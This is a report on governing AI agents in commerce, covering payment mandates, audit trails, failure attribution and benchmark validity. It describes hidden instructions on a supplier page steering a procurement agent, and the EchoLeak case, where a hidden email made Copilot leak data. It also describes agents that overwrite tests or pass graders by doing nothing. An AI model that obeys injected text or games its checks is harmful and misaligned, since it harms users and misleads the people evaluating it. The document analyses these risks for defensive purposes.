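Payment systems have gone further, because a merchant that ships goods to an unauthorised agent may lose both the goods and the money. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two linked mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the user pays and goes to the companies handling the payment, including the credential provider, which releases the card or account details.

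If the user is present, they see the final order and approve it on a trusted surface, a screen the language model doesn't control. This creates a closed mandate for that order. If the user will be away, they sign open mandates containing conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

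When the price falls to $95, say, the merchant sends a signed checkout with the shoes and the price. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. Each contains a hash, a short code calculated from the checkout that changes if anyone alters the checkout. The merchant verifies the hash and the conditions on the order, while the credential provider checks the conditions on payment, such as the budget. These checks must run in ordinary code even if the merchant uses an agent, because AP2 treats any agent in the process as a potential attacker.

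One rule doesn't fit well with that assumption. An agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, since it could otherwise approve several orders under one permission. As written, the rule makes the shopping agent responsible for this, and a compromised agent might ignore it. Merchants and payment companies would therefore be safer keeping their own record of which mandates an agent has used.

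After the purchase, the mandates and signed receipts are meant to show what the user authorised and what each party accepted. In UCP, a checkout standard that works with AP2, the shopping platform's signature also covers the merchant's, so the signatures no longer match if either side later changes the terms. AP2 allows a trusted agent provider to sign in the user's place, but this evidence is weaker because it shows that the provider vouched for the user's approval, which the user may dispute.

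PayPal describes AP2's mandates as "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants, but AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve disputes or how long parties must keep the records. The current specification also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so a chain like the one in the table above would need additional rules.

### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks start with how merchants and banks can recognise an agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a merchant's website. The merchant checks the signature against a public key provided by Visa, which helps it tell a shopping agent from a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses tokens that replace the card number and are linked to a registered agent. Visa also uses tokens for agent payments, so the two approaches differ mainly in emphasis.

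| Evidence | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation token (South and colleagues) | The user gave this agent certain powers | Whether the user wanted this particular order |
| Checkout mandate (AP2) | The user approved the order, or conditions that it met | Whether the agent overlooked a better offer |
| Payment mandate (AP2) | The user authorised payment for that order | Whether the goods arrived |
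| Visa's signed request | A recognised agent contacted this merchant | What the cardholder asked for |
| Mastercard's agent token | The cardholder let this agent use the card | Whether the goods match the request |

When a cardholder asked for two tickets and received four, the checkout mandate is the most useful record here, because the other evidence mainly concerns who acted and who paid. The networks can also let cardholders set limits, but a spending limit doesn't specify which goods to buy.

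Mastercard's scheme is live in Australia, while work on AP2 as a standard continues. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. NIST describes FIDO's work on linking agents to user identities as early-stage.

There are few public figures on how widely these schemes are used. AP2 works inside commerce protocols, and only about a fifth of the agent orders in Forter's data used such protocols. AP2 mandates therefore probably covered no more than that fifth, and perhaps far less.

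### Valid mandates that people read differently

Suppose a mandate allows purchases of up to $10,000 and the agent finds servers for $9,800, or $10,780 with 10% sales tax. If the buyer meant the limit to include tax but the seller's software applies it to the price before tax, both can check the same genuine mandate and disagree about whether it allows the purchase. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing a marketplace agree on the meaning of terms such as "place order" and "delivery".

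Limits can also disappear between systems. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service correctly accepts the credential, and the agent can now send anything to anyone. If P is the set of effects the user approved and E is the set that the credentials and other controls allow, the system needs

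E ⊆ P.

Here, a message to Bob is in E but not in P. Checking the credential's signature more carefully wouldn't help, because the restriction was lost before it reached the mail service. Either the credential has to specify the recipient and content, or another component has to check them before the message reaches the service.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse valid authority. Norm Hardy described this problem, known as the confused deputy, in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a directory that also held billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

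A procurement agent is more exposed to manipulation because it takes instructions in ordinary language and reads text written by strangers. A supplier's web page might contain hidden instructions to choose a more expensive server. If the price stays below the limit, the purchase still passes checks on the agent's identity, mandate and signature. The merchant's checks don't protect the buyer if the merchant wrote the hidden instructions.

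Zhou and Zhang propose separating information that helps an agent make a permitted choice from instructions that would expand its authority. If the user has allowed the agent to write to a partner company's contact, a trusted directory can supply Alice's address. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would add a new recipient, which requires approval from someone entitled to give it. Restricting the document to a yes-or-no answer doesn't solve the problem, because a "yes" to "is this approved for release?" can be enough to leak confidential data.

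Narrower mandates limit the damage an attacker can do, since permission to buy one model from one supplier is harder to misuse than permission to buy "suitable servers". Having the user approve the final order should help too, but testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which is a reason not to rely on it. Proof that the user clicked to approve may not show that they noticed the wrong server.

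### Incompatible systems

A seller can use a mandate only if its software can read it. AP2's documentation warns of a patchwork of closed payment systems, in which a user's agent works with only some shops and merchants pay to support several schemes. AP2 is meant to prevent this, but for now it is another scheme for merchants to support. Reid and colleagues find the same risk in agent identity more generally, and note that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting different vendors' systems.

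Until there is a common format for showing who authorised an agent, and for what, a marketplace can require its participants to use a single format. On the open internet, a seller may have to choose between refusing an agent it can't verify and accepting weaker evidence, such as a prepaid order.

### The cost in privacy

If every agent must identify itself everywhere, somebody can build a detailed record of its principal's activities. South and colleagues acknowledge that identity providers in their design could track an agent across services. One alternative is a verifiable credential, a signed set of claims from which the holder reveals only what a transaction requires. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and disclose it only when there is good reason, such as legal action. They also warn that leaked activity logs could help attackers find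 valuable targets.

Businesses also have reason for caution because a buyer that presents a $10,000 mandate at the start of a negotiation shows the seller the most it can pay. AP2 reduces this problem by putting the budget in the payment mandate, which doesn't go to the merchant. But one company may act as both merchant and payment processor, so the seller may still sometimes see the budget.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes identifying an agent's owner only when there is a reason to investigate. An investigator places distinctive content (a canary) where the agent will process it, and the agent's provider searches for it to find the owner's account. The paper reports near-perfect detection when nobody tries to evade the method, and describes a type of canary that survives paraphrasing. The method avoids registering every agent in advance, but it depends on the provider's cooperation,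 and there may be no provider to ask if someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. It also doesn't show what the owner authorised, so a seller would still need a mandate before shipping the servers.

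## Records that let a failure be traced

A mandate records what an agent is allowed to do. If the wrong servers arrive, the buyer also needs a trace of what the agents did, to find out which ones took part and where the order went wrong. The entries for handoffs between agents matter most, because information gets lost there and responsibility may pass from one party to another.

### What to record at each handoff

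Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effect, with one entry for each handoff. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, also want a record of every human approval, override and correction. They use an email agent to illustrate their list but don't test the list.

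In the server purchase, the entry for the moment when the procurement agent accepted the $14,000 offer could look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Procurement agent, with its instance number, model version and settings |
| For whom? | The buyer |
| Under which mandate? | Limit of $20,000, read on Monday |
| On what input? | The seller's final offer and all the other text the model received |
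| With what output? | A message accepting the servers at $14,000 |
| With what effect? | The seller's order number, or "unconfirmed" if no reply arrived |
| Who approved it? | Nobody, because the price was below the limit |

The mandate row would show that the agent relied on an outdated limit. Output and effect need separate rows because sending an acceptance doesn't prove that the seller received it. The harness should write the entry because a model's account of its own actions may be wrong.

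Failures are harder to trace when the record omits agents' inputs, which are tempting to leave out because they take up the most space. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded everything each agent received and produced. A model that could search the full traces and was given the correct answer to the task identified the agent at fault in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Without the inputs, those figures fell to 56% and 19%. They also estimate that at least 21% of the failures in an older dataset, which contains only outputs, can't be reliably attributed by anyone.

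### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting records from running software. It divides a job into spans, each covering one operation, such as a tool call. All the spans in a job carry the same trace ID, and each refers to the span that started it, so an engineer can see which agent made which call. Several commercial tools for inspecting agents use this structure.

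OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, as published in 2025, give standard names to operations such as creating an agent, invoking it and running a tool. They also standardise fields for the agent's name and ID, the model, the conversation and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). OpenTelemetry still labelled the conventions as in development.

By default, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and answers because it may be sensitive. A deployer that keeps the default loses the inputs that made such a difference in Chen and colleagues' test. The 2025 conventions also have no standard field for the mandate, whether an action took effect, or who could undo it. A deployer can add its own fields, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them.

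A company can pass a trace ID to another company in a standard web header. The receiving company may discard it and start a new trace, which is common where outside requests enter a secure network. If both companies keep the ID, they can use it to match their records, but it gives neither a right to see the other's.

### Three logs of one purchase

Suppose the buyer, the seller and the payment provider all keep careful logs but share no transaction identifier. When the buyer asks what happened on Thursday afternoon, the logs contain these entries:

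| Log | Reference | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Session 8841 | 15:00:04 | Agent accepts offer at $14,000 |
| Seller | Order 2207 | 15:00:31 | Customer's agent accepts $14,000 |
| Seller | Order 2208 | 15:00:52 | Customer's agent accepts $14,000 |
| Payment provider | Payment 915 | 15:01:10 | Buyer pays $14,000 |

The second order may come from another customer who wanted the same servers, or it may be a duplicate, sent because the buyer's agent lost the first confirmation and tried again. The payment could belong to either order. The timestamps don't help much, because the three companies' clocks may differ by more than the 21 seconds between the orders. Even if every entry is accurate, the buyer can't tell whether it has bought one set of servers or two.

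The seller could settle this by sharing its log, but the log may contain the lowest price its agent would have accepted. Reid and colleagues' point about losing unilateral reach therefore applies to evidence as well as control.

### Signed records and a shared log

The marketplace could prevent most of this confusion by giving each negotiation a transaction ID and requiring all three companies to record it, along with the identities of the agents involved. Order 2208 would then be a duplicate if it had the same ID as order 2207, and a separate deal if it had a different one.

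Each participant would also sign its own entries, and the buyer's and seller's entries would include a hash of the agreed terms. If the hashes differ, the companies recorded different terms, so an investigator can start there.

To stop anyone from quietly rewriting the history, the marketplace could keep a tamper-evident log, in which each entry is chained to the one before:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes the price in an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The marketplace regularly sends the latest hash to all participants, so any of them can detect a change by recalculating the chain. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, works similarly.

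The chain doesn't show when an entry was never written. Requiring a signed receipt for every message would expose many such gaps, because the sender would notice a missing receipt. The marketplace could also show different companies different versions of the log, so participants need to compare the hashes they receive.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed a record, but not that the record is true. The buyer's signed entry would still give the outdated limit, and an investigator would learn that it was outdated only from a different record, the access-management system's entry for the correction. For the same reason, a delivery record from the freight company is better evidence that the servers arrived than the seller's signed statement that it sent them.

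In *Designing Accountability into the Agentic Economy*, Matanda (2026) makes the related objection that recording agents' actions on a blockchain ledger, as some have proposed, doesn't determine whether those actions were appropriate.

Someone must also be able to read the records. In a federated audit, each company would keep its full traces, and the marketplace's terms would let an independent auditor request every entry with a given transaction ID. For the server purchase, the auditor could establish that the buyer's agent used an outdated limit and that the correction never reached the seller. The cryptography is well established, but there seems to be little evidence of how such audits work when the companies' agents have opposing interests.

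### Finding the faulty step automatically

Traces can run to more than a hundred steps, so researchers have tried to get language models to read them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions that required research on the web or in files. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

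For each run, three experts marked the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial judgements.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same errors. It identified the right agent 53.5% of the time when given the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when shown one step at a time. These are the paper's headline accuracies, but no single method achieved both. On the short logs, GPT-4o found the right step about 13% of the time when given the whole log, worse than the 19% expected from guessing. On the longest logs, its accuracy for the step was close to zero with every method.

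Results improved a great deal in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model link each step to the earlier steps whose information it uses. The model then flags suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and picks the decisive error. In one example, an agent retrieved the right ranking of films at step 12, another agent misread it at step 16, and the wrong answer appeared at step 19. The system correctly identified step 16 as the decisive error. With GLM-5.2, it found the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 runs and the right step in 52.7%.

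Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, also turn the log into a graph, which a second agent explores while checking the original entries. Part of their gain comes from simply grouping consecutive steps by the same agent. On the short logs, that alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Claude Opus 5 improved by only 2.4 points, so a well-organised log seems to matter most when a weaker model reads it.

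*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models with plain prompts. Its percentages imply that it used only 28 of the long logs, so three more correct answers would raise a score by almost 11 points.

| Test | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of each, GPT-4o | Average of short and long | 53.5% | 14.2% |
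| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5 | 125 short | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5 | 58 long | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | 28 long | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Pooling Bakish and colleagues' two results gives about 47% for the step, so Deng and colleagues appear to have the best result on the full dataset. Failures remain much harder to trace in long logs than in short ones, and long logs are where a person would most want help.

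### Failures without a single culprit

These scores assume that each failure has one decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) checked this assumption in simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. They looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Of 596 failures, 66 (11%) had such a change. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible.

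By convention, the researchers label those failures at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always picks the last step, regardless of what happened, is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. A high score may reflect this convention and have little to do with diagnosis.

Failures with several causes are harder still to trace. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, trace failures back from a user's complaint. Across 50 runs from telecoms operations, some with more than one root cause, their method found at least one true cause 47% of the time. On average, only about a fifth of the steps it flagged were real causes.

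Which agent was at fault also depends on the rule for assigning blame. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent approves it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the research agent is at fault because its mistake came first. Barrak's rule gives the same result because it does not blame the checker. Chen and colleagues blame the checker if its job was to catch such errors, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker approved the fact. Two companies that share a perfect trace could still disagree about whose agent was at fault unless their contract specifies the rule.

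High scores on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, also warrant some caution. The dataset has 12,326 runs into which researchers inserted errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Deng and colleagues found the step with the error in 80.3% of a sample of 300, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because accuracy on them is already near the maximum. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that inserted errors can leave clues. In two of the dataset's systems, a simple classifier that read each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of the errors.

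In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning always stopped at the error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after that point, the scores of models trained on the dataset's labels fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of models without that training fell by at most nine. Deng and colleagues don't train their models on the labels, so relying on where the reasoning stops probably doesn't explain their result. But this shortcut is a good reason to distrust a specially trained tool that a vendor has tested only on inserted errors.

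For now, automated attribution is most useful to engineers, who can check a suggested step in a few minutes. It can also show which agent fails most often across many runs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' original methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, despite their poor results on individual runs. A claim against another company needs stronger evidence than the output of a tool that identifies the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time. These tests also didn't involve companies with a reason to withhold their logs.

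### What incident investigators need

When an agent causes harm, people outside the company may need to understand why. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods that aviation and other safety-critical fields use to find chains of causes. They distinguish system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, their term for faulty behaviour, which doesn't imply a human-like mind. In the server purchase, the system factor was a harness that read the limit only once. The contextual factor was a negotiation that lasted days, and the cognitive error was accepting a price without checking the limit again.

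Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask:

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and version, links to public documentation | Design and training documents, change logs, and access to the system in severe cases |
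| Tools | Names, versions and what they let the agent do | Each attempted action, the tool's response, its state before and after, and any errors |

Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Public notices describe the attack but not why the model followed the instructions. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the details of the fix.

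Public incident databases rarely contain anything like this. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely largely on news reports, and companies have little incentive to volunteer more. The details of the PocketOS deletion are public mainly because the company's founder and Railway each published an account.

Matanda found that the developer and deployer were both named in 89.7% of 214 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Among incidents involving fully autonomous systems, 22.6% had an unknown party. The sample covers AI incidents of all kinds, mostly involving one organisation's system, so it provides little evidence about chains of agents. It does suggest that learning whose system was involved is usually easier than learning what went wrong inside it.

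Few companies have to share more. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the third draft of the accompanying code of practice, those reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Under EU data protection law, a deployer whose agent leaks personal data generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An overspend on servers would trigger neither duty, so the buyer would get only the information that the contract, the marketplace's terms or a court entitled it to. Some proposals for liability rules would make logging compulsory so that courts can apportion fault.

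### Cost, confidentiality and personal data

A company can keep complete inputs without saving the full text at every step, because most of it repeats from the step before. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, saving the full input every time takes about 10 million tokens. Saving each addition once takes 200,000, and the harness can rebuild any input from those. Many monitoring systems reduce storage by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but it may leave out the run in which the agent bought the servers, and then investigators have no trace of that failure to examine.

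Confidentiality is a stronger objection, since a complete trace may reveal a company's negotiating strategy to its counterparty. One remedy is selective disclosure, in which each company stores its records privately and puts only a hash of each field in the shared log. In a dispute, the buyer could reveal its spending limit and the time of acceptance, and the auditor could check both against the hashes without seeing anything else. Each company needs to mix a secret random value into each field before hashing it, because otherwise the seller could hash every plausible price until one matched. The marketplace's terms should specify which fields a company must reveal, or each side will disclose only what helps its case.

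Deleting an old entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain, which is a problem if the entry contains personal data. If the shared log contains only hashes, a company can delete the private record and its random value without breaking the chain. The remaining hash is almost useless, although a regulator might still treat it as personal data.

Ezell and colleagues recommend deleting complete logs after a default period and keeping them longer if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work, such as making purchases. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some customers can arrange for the developer to keep nothing, in which case the deployer's own trace may be the only copy.

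Thirty days would often be too short a time to keep logs. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip 81 days after Claude submitted it, so the log would already have been deleted. A deployer could instead set the period by type of action, deleting records of routine searches after a month and keeping records of orders for as long as the seller or the bank can dispute them.

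## What benchmarks for tool-using agents measure and leave out

To judge an agent before it places real orders, a deployer usually starts with its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a method for marking the results. Most agent benchmarks report how often the agent completed the task. That helps in choosing a model, but it shows little about what the agent did when it failed, which the deployer is accountable for.

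### The parts of a benchmark

τ-bench (the Greek letter is "tau") is one of the most widely used tests of agents that deal with customers. The company behind it builds such agents itself and released the first version in June 2024, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*. In the airline tasks, the agent does the job of a support worker. The test has five parts:

- The environment is a simulated database of flights, customers and bookings, with a policy manual.
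- The task is a customer's request. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.
- The tools let the agent search for flights, change bookings and issue refunds.
- The grader is a program that decides whether the agent passed.
- The score is the share of tasks passed.

OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a running test of many models on the second version's airline tasks, explains how the grader works. Each task comes with a reference solution, a list of the tool calls that a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, the grader runs those calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for anything the customer needed to be told, such as a total. Each check gives 0 or 1:

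reward = (database matches) × (required text present).

There is no partial credit. In one task, a customer wants to downgrade five business-class bookings and know the total saving. GPT-4o mini made all five changes correctly but gave the saving as $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it scored zero. In another, a customer asks to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the policy. The same model cancelled it, promised a $208 refund and also scored zero. On a different attempt at that task, it refused and passed.

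Comparing the whole database is a good design because it catches unrequested changes as well as missing ones. But the grader checks only the final state, and an agent that reads another customer's details, or skips the identity check before making a correct change, leaves the same database as a careful agent. The tasks also include written expectations, such as that the agent should refuse a cancellation, but OpenRouter's grader doesn't check them.

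### Newer versions and current scores

The second version, from 2025, added telephone support tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk the customer through some steps. The third, from March 2026, added voice calls and banking. Voice is harder because one misheard letter in a confirmation code can stop the agent from verifying a caller. At launch, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks under realistic conditions, compared with about 54% for text models that don't reason at length before answering.

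*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the 97 banking tasks. The agent works from 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 of them and nearly ten tool calls. The agent can learn about 51 of the tools only by finding them in the documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

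The best result at launch was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents the right documents, the best score was only 39.7%, so finding the information was not the only difficulty. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The top score has roughly doubled in less than nine months, but the best agent still fails about half the tasks.

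The older airline tasks no longer separate the leading models well. GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's list on 20 November 2026 with 80.0%, but the top 39 entries were within five points of each other, and repeated runs of the same model often varied by two or three points. A high score also depends on which tasks the designers wrote. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated harder tasks that combined the tools in more varied ways, and models with near-maximum scores on τ²-bench did worse on them.

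### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that scores 80% may fail the same fifth of tasks every time or a different fifth on each run. Researchers use two measures of repeated attempts. One, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If an agent has a 90% chance on each independent attempt, then

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 100%

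pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

Measuring whether an agent succeeds at least once in eight attempts suits a programmer who can run it eight times and keep the version that works. Measuring whether it succeeds every time is more relevant to a company whose agent handles eight similar orders, because all eight need to be right.

The 43% figure is based on the assumption that every task has the same 90% chance of success. If the agent instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the rest, it scores 90% both on a single attempt and on pass^8. This agent is much easier to govern, because the deployer can find out which tasks it fails and give them to a person.

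In 2024, GPT-4o passed all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of τ-bench's retail tasks, according to Future AGI. In Shi and colleagues' banking tests, no agent succeeded on all four attempts at more than 13.4% of tasks. If every task had had the same 25.5% chance of success on each attempt, agents would have passed all four attempts on only about 0.4% of tasks, so they must have solved some tasks fairly dependably and others almost never.

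### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They propose twelve measures in four groups, designed to be separate from accuracy:

| Group | What it covers | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
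| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request | Injected faults, renamed fields, paraphrases |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how seriously | A language model judges the run |

For a task that the agent completes in a fraction p of its runs, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails a task is predictable.

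Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in different orders. Rewording a request still reduced many models' accuracy. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

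The project's online results allow a closer comparison of two OpenAI models. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3%, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5%. These percentages fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five in the paper, which would mean 47 successes in 78 runs for GPT-5.2 and 62 for GPT-5.5. The number of tasks with the same outcome on all three runs rose only from 20 to 21. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three runs in 18 or 19 tasks (about 70%).

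GPT-5.5 was 19 points more accurate than GPT-5.2 but did not comply with the rules more often. The judge found a violation in five of GPT-5.5's runs and four of GPT-5.2's. A difference of one run doesn't show that the newer model is worse, but these results don't show that the gain in accuracy made it safer either. Across all 15 models, however, the most recent frontier models had markedly fewer violations than older ones.

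The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its safety results depend on a language model's judgement. Where possible, the models ran at the setting that minimises randomness in their output, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

### Faults in tasks and graders

All these measures depend on the benchmark scoring the work correctly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a three-part checklist for testing whether it does. The first part, task validity, requires that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is supposed to test. The second, outcome validity, requires that a pass shows the agent did the job. The third covers how openly the designers report their methods and known weaknesses. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity,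 seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

In 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, the correct response was to change nothing, so an agent that returned only empty messages passed them. Its score of 38% beat the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. In another 2% of tasks, the grader looked for a particular piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database. Zhu and colleagues found faults of other kinds elsewhere:

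| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests | 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test data varied in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignored irrelevant extra text and accepted some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
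| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Live websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench (attacking websites) | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5% too high |

CVE-Bench fixed that fault and another one, which together had inflated scores by about 33 points. Some newer benchmarks use the checklist from the start. For example, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the checklist's three parts and acknowledges that it lacks a comparison with human researchers.

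τ-bench has also had many repairs. An audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used only 26. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others expected the agent to cancel flights that the policy said it must not cancel. In results from early 2026, the best accuracy was 83.1% on the corrected set, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, and 58.8% on all 50 tasks, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original set. The third version includes corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. Future AGI counts more than 75 of them and points out that the 2024 tasks are still online without the corrections, so a score means little unless it comes with a version.

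Researchers disagree about whether the repairs are complete. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that the English one still contains impossible tasks and tasks without a single right answer, and that its way of combining scores inflates some models' results. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) is more favourable. Three language models judged how well the tasks, policies and expected behaviour in the third version fit together, and gave average marks of 1.00 for airline and 0.92 for retail. Such judges compare written descriptions, so they could easily miss a task that fails only when an agent tries to complete it.

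An agent can still pass by doing nothing, at least in OpenRouter's version. When the correct response is to refuse, an agent that transfers every customer to a human passes too. The check for required text can also be too strict. An agent that correctly tells a customer the saving is "$23,552.50" fails because the required text is "23553".

The simulated customer is another source of error. It may end the conversation too early or reveal its hidden instructions, and replacing the model that plays it changes every agent's score. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real people on the same 165 tasks to measure how much their behaviour differs. Scores also depend on the harness. Princeton University's *HAL* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench with a harness based on Claude Code. After correcting some grading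 errors by hand, the team declared the benchmark solved. A deployer using a different harness can't assume that a published score applies to its own agent.

### Equal scores, unequal losses

Even if the grader made no errors, the scores would not show how much harm each failure does. On the airline tasks, an agent scores zero both for misreporting a saving, which one email may correct, and for cancelling a ticket against the rules, which may leave a customer without a flight.

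Suppose two procurement agents each attempt 1,000 tasks and fail 100. Each of agent A's failures costs $5 of an employee's time. Ninety of agent B's failures cost the same, but each of the other ten sends $2,000 to the wrong account, and nobody can recover the money.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Failures costing $5 | 100 | 90 |
| Lost payments of $2,000 | 0 | 10 |
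| Total loss | $500 | $20,450 |

The expected loss per task is the frequency of each type of failure multiplied by its cost, summed over all types. It is 50 cents for agent A and $20.45 for agent B. Improving agent B's success rate may barely reduce its loss. If its developers fixed 80 of the cheap failures, the success rate would rise to 98%, but the expected loss would fall only to $20.05 per task. Holding payments for approval could save far more while hardly changing the success rate.

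A short test may not reveal the difference. If 1% of tasks end in a lost payment, a single run through 97 tasks has a 38% chance (0.99⁹⁷) of containing no lost payments. The deployer would need to run about 300 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

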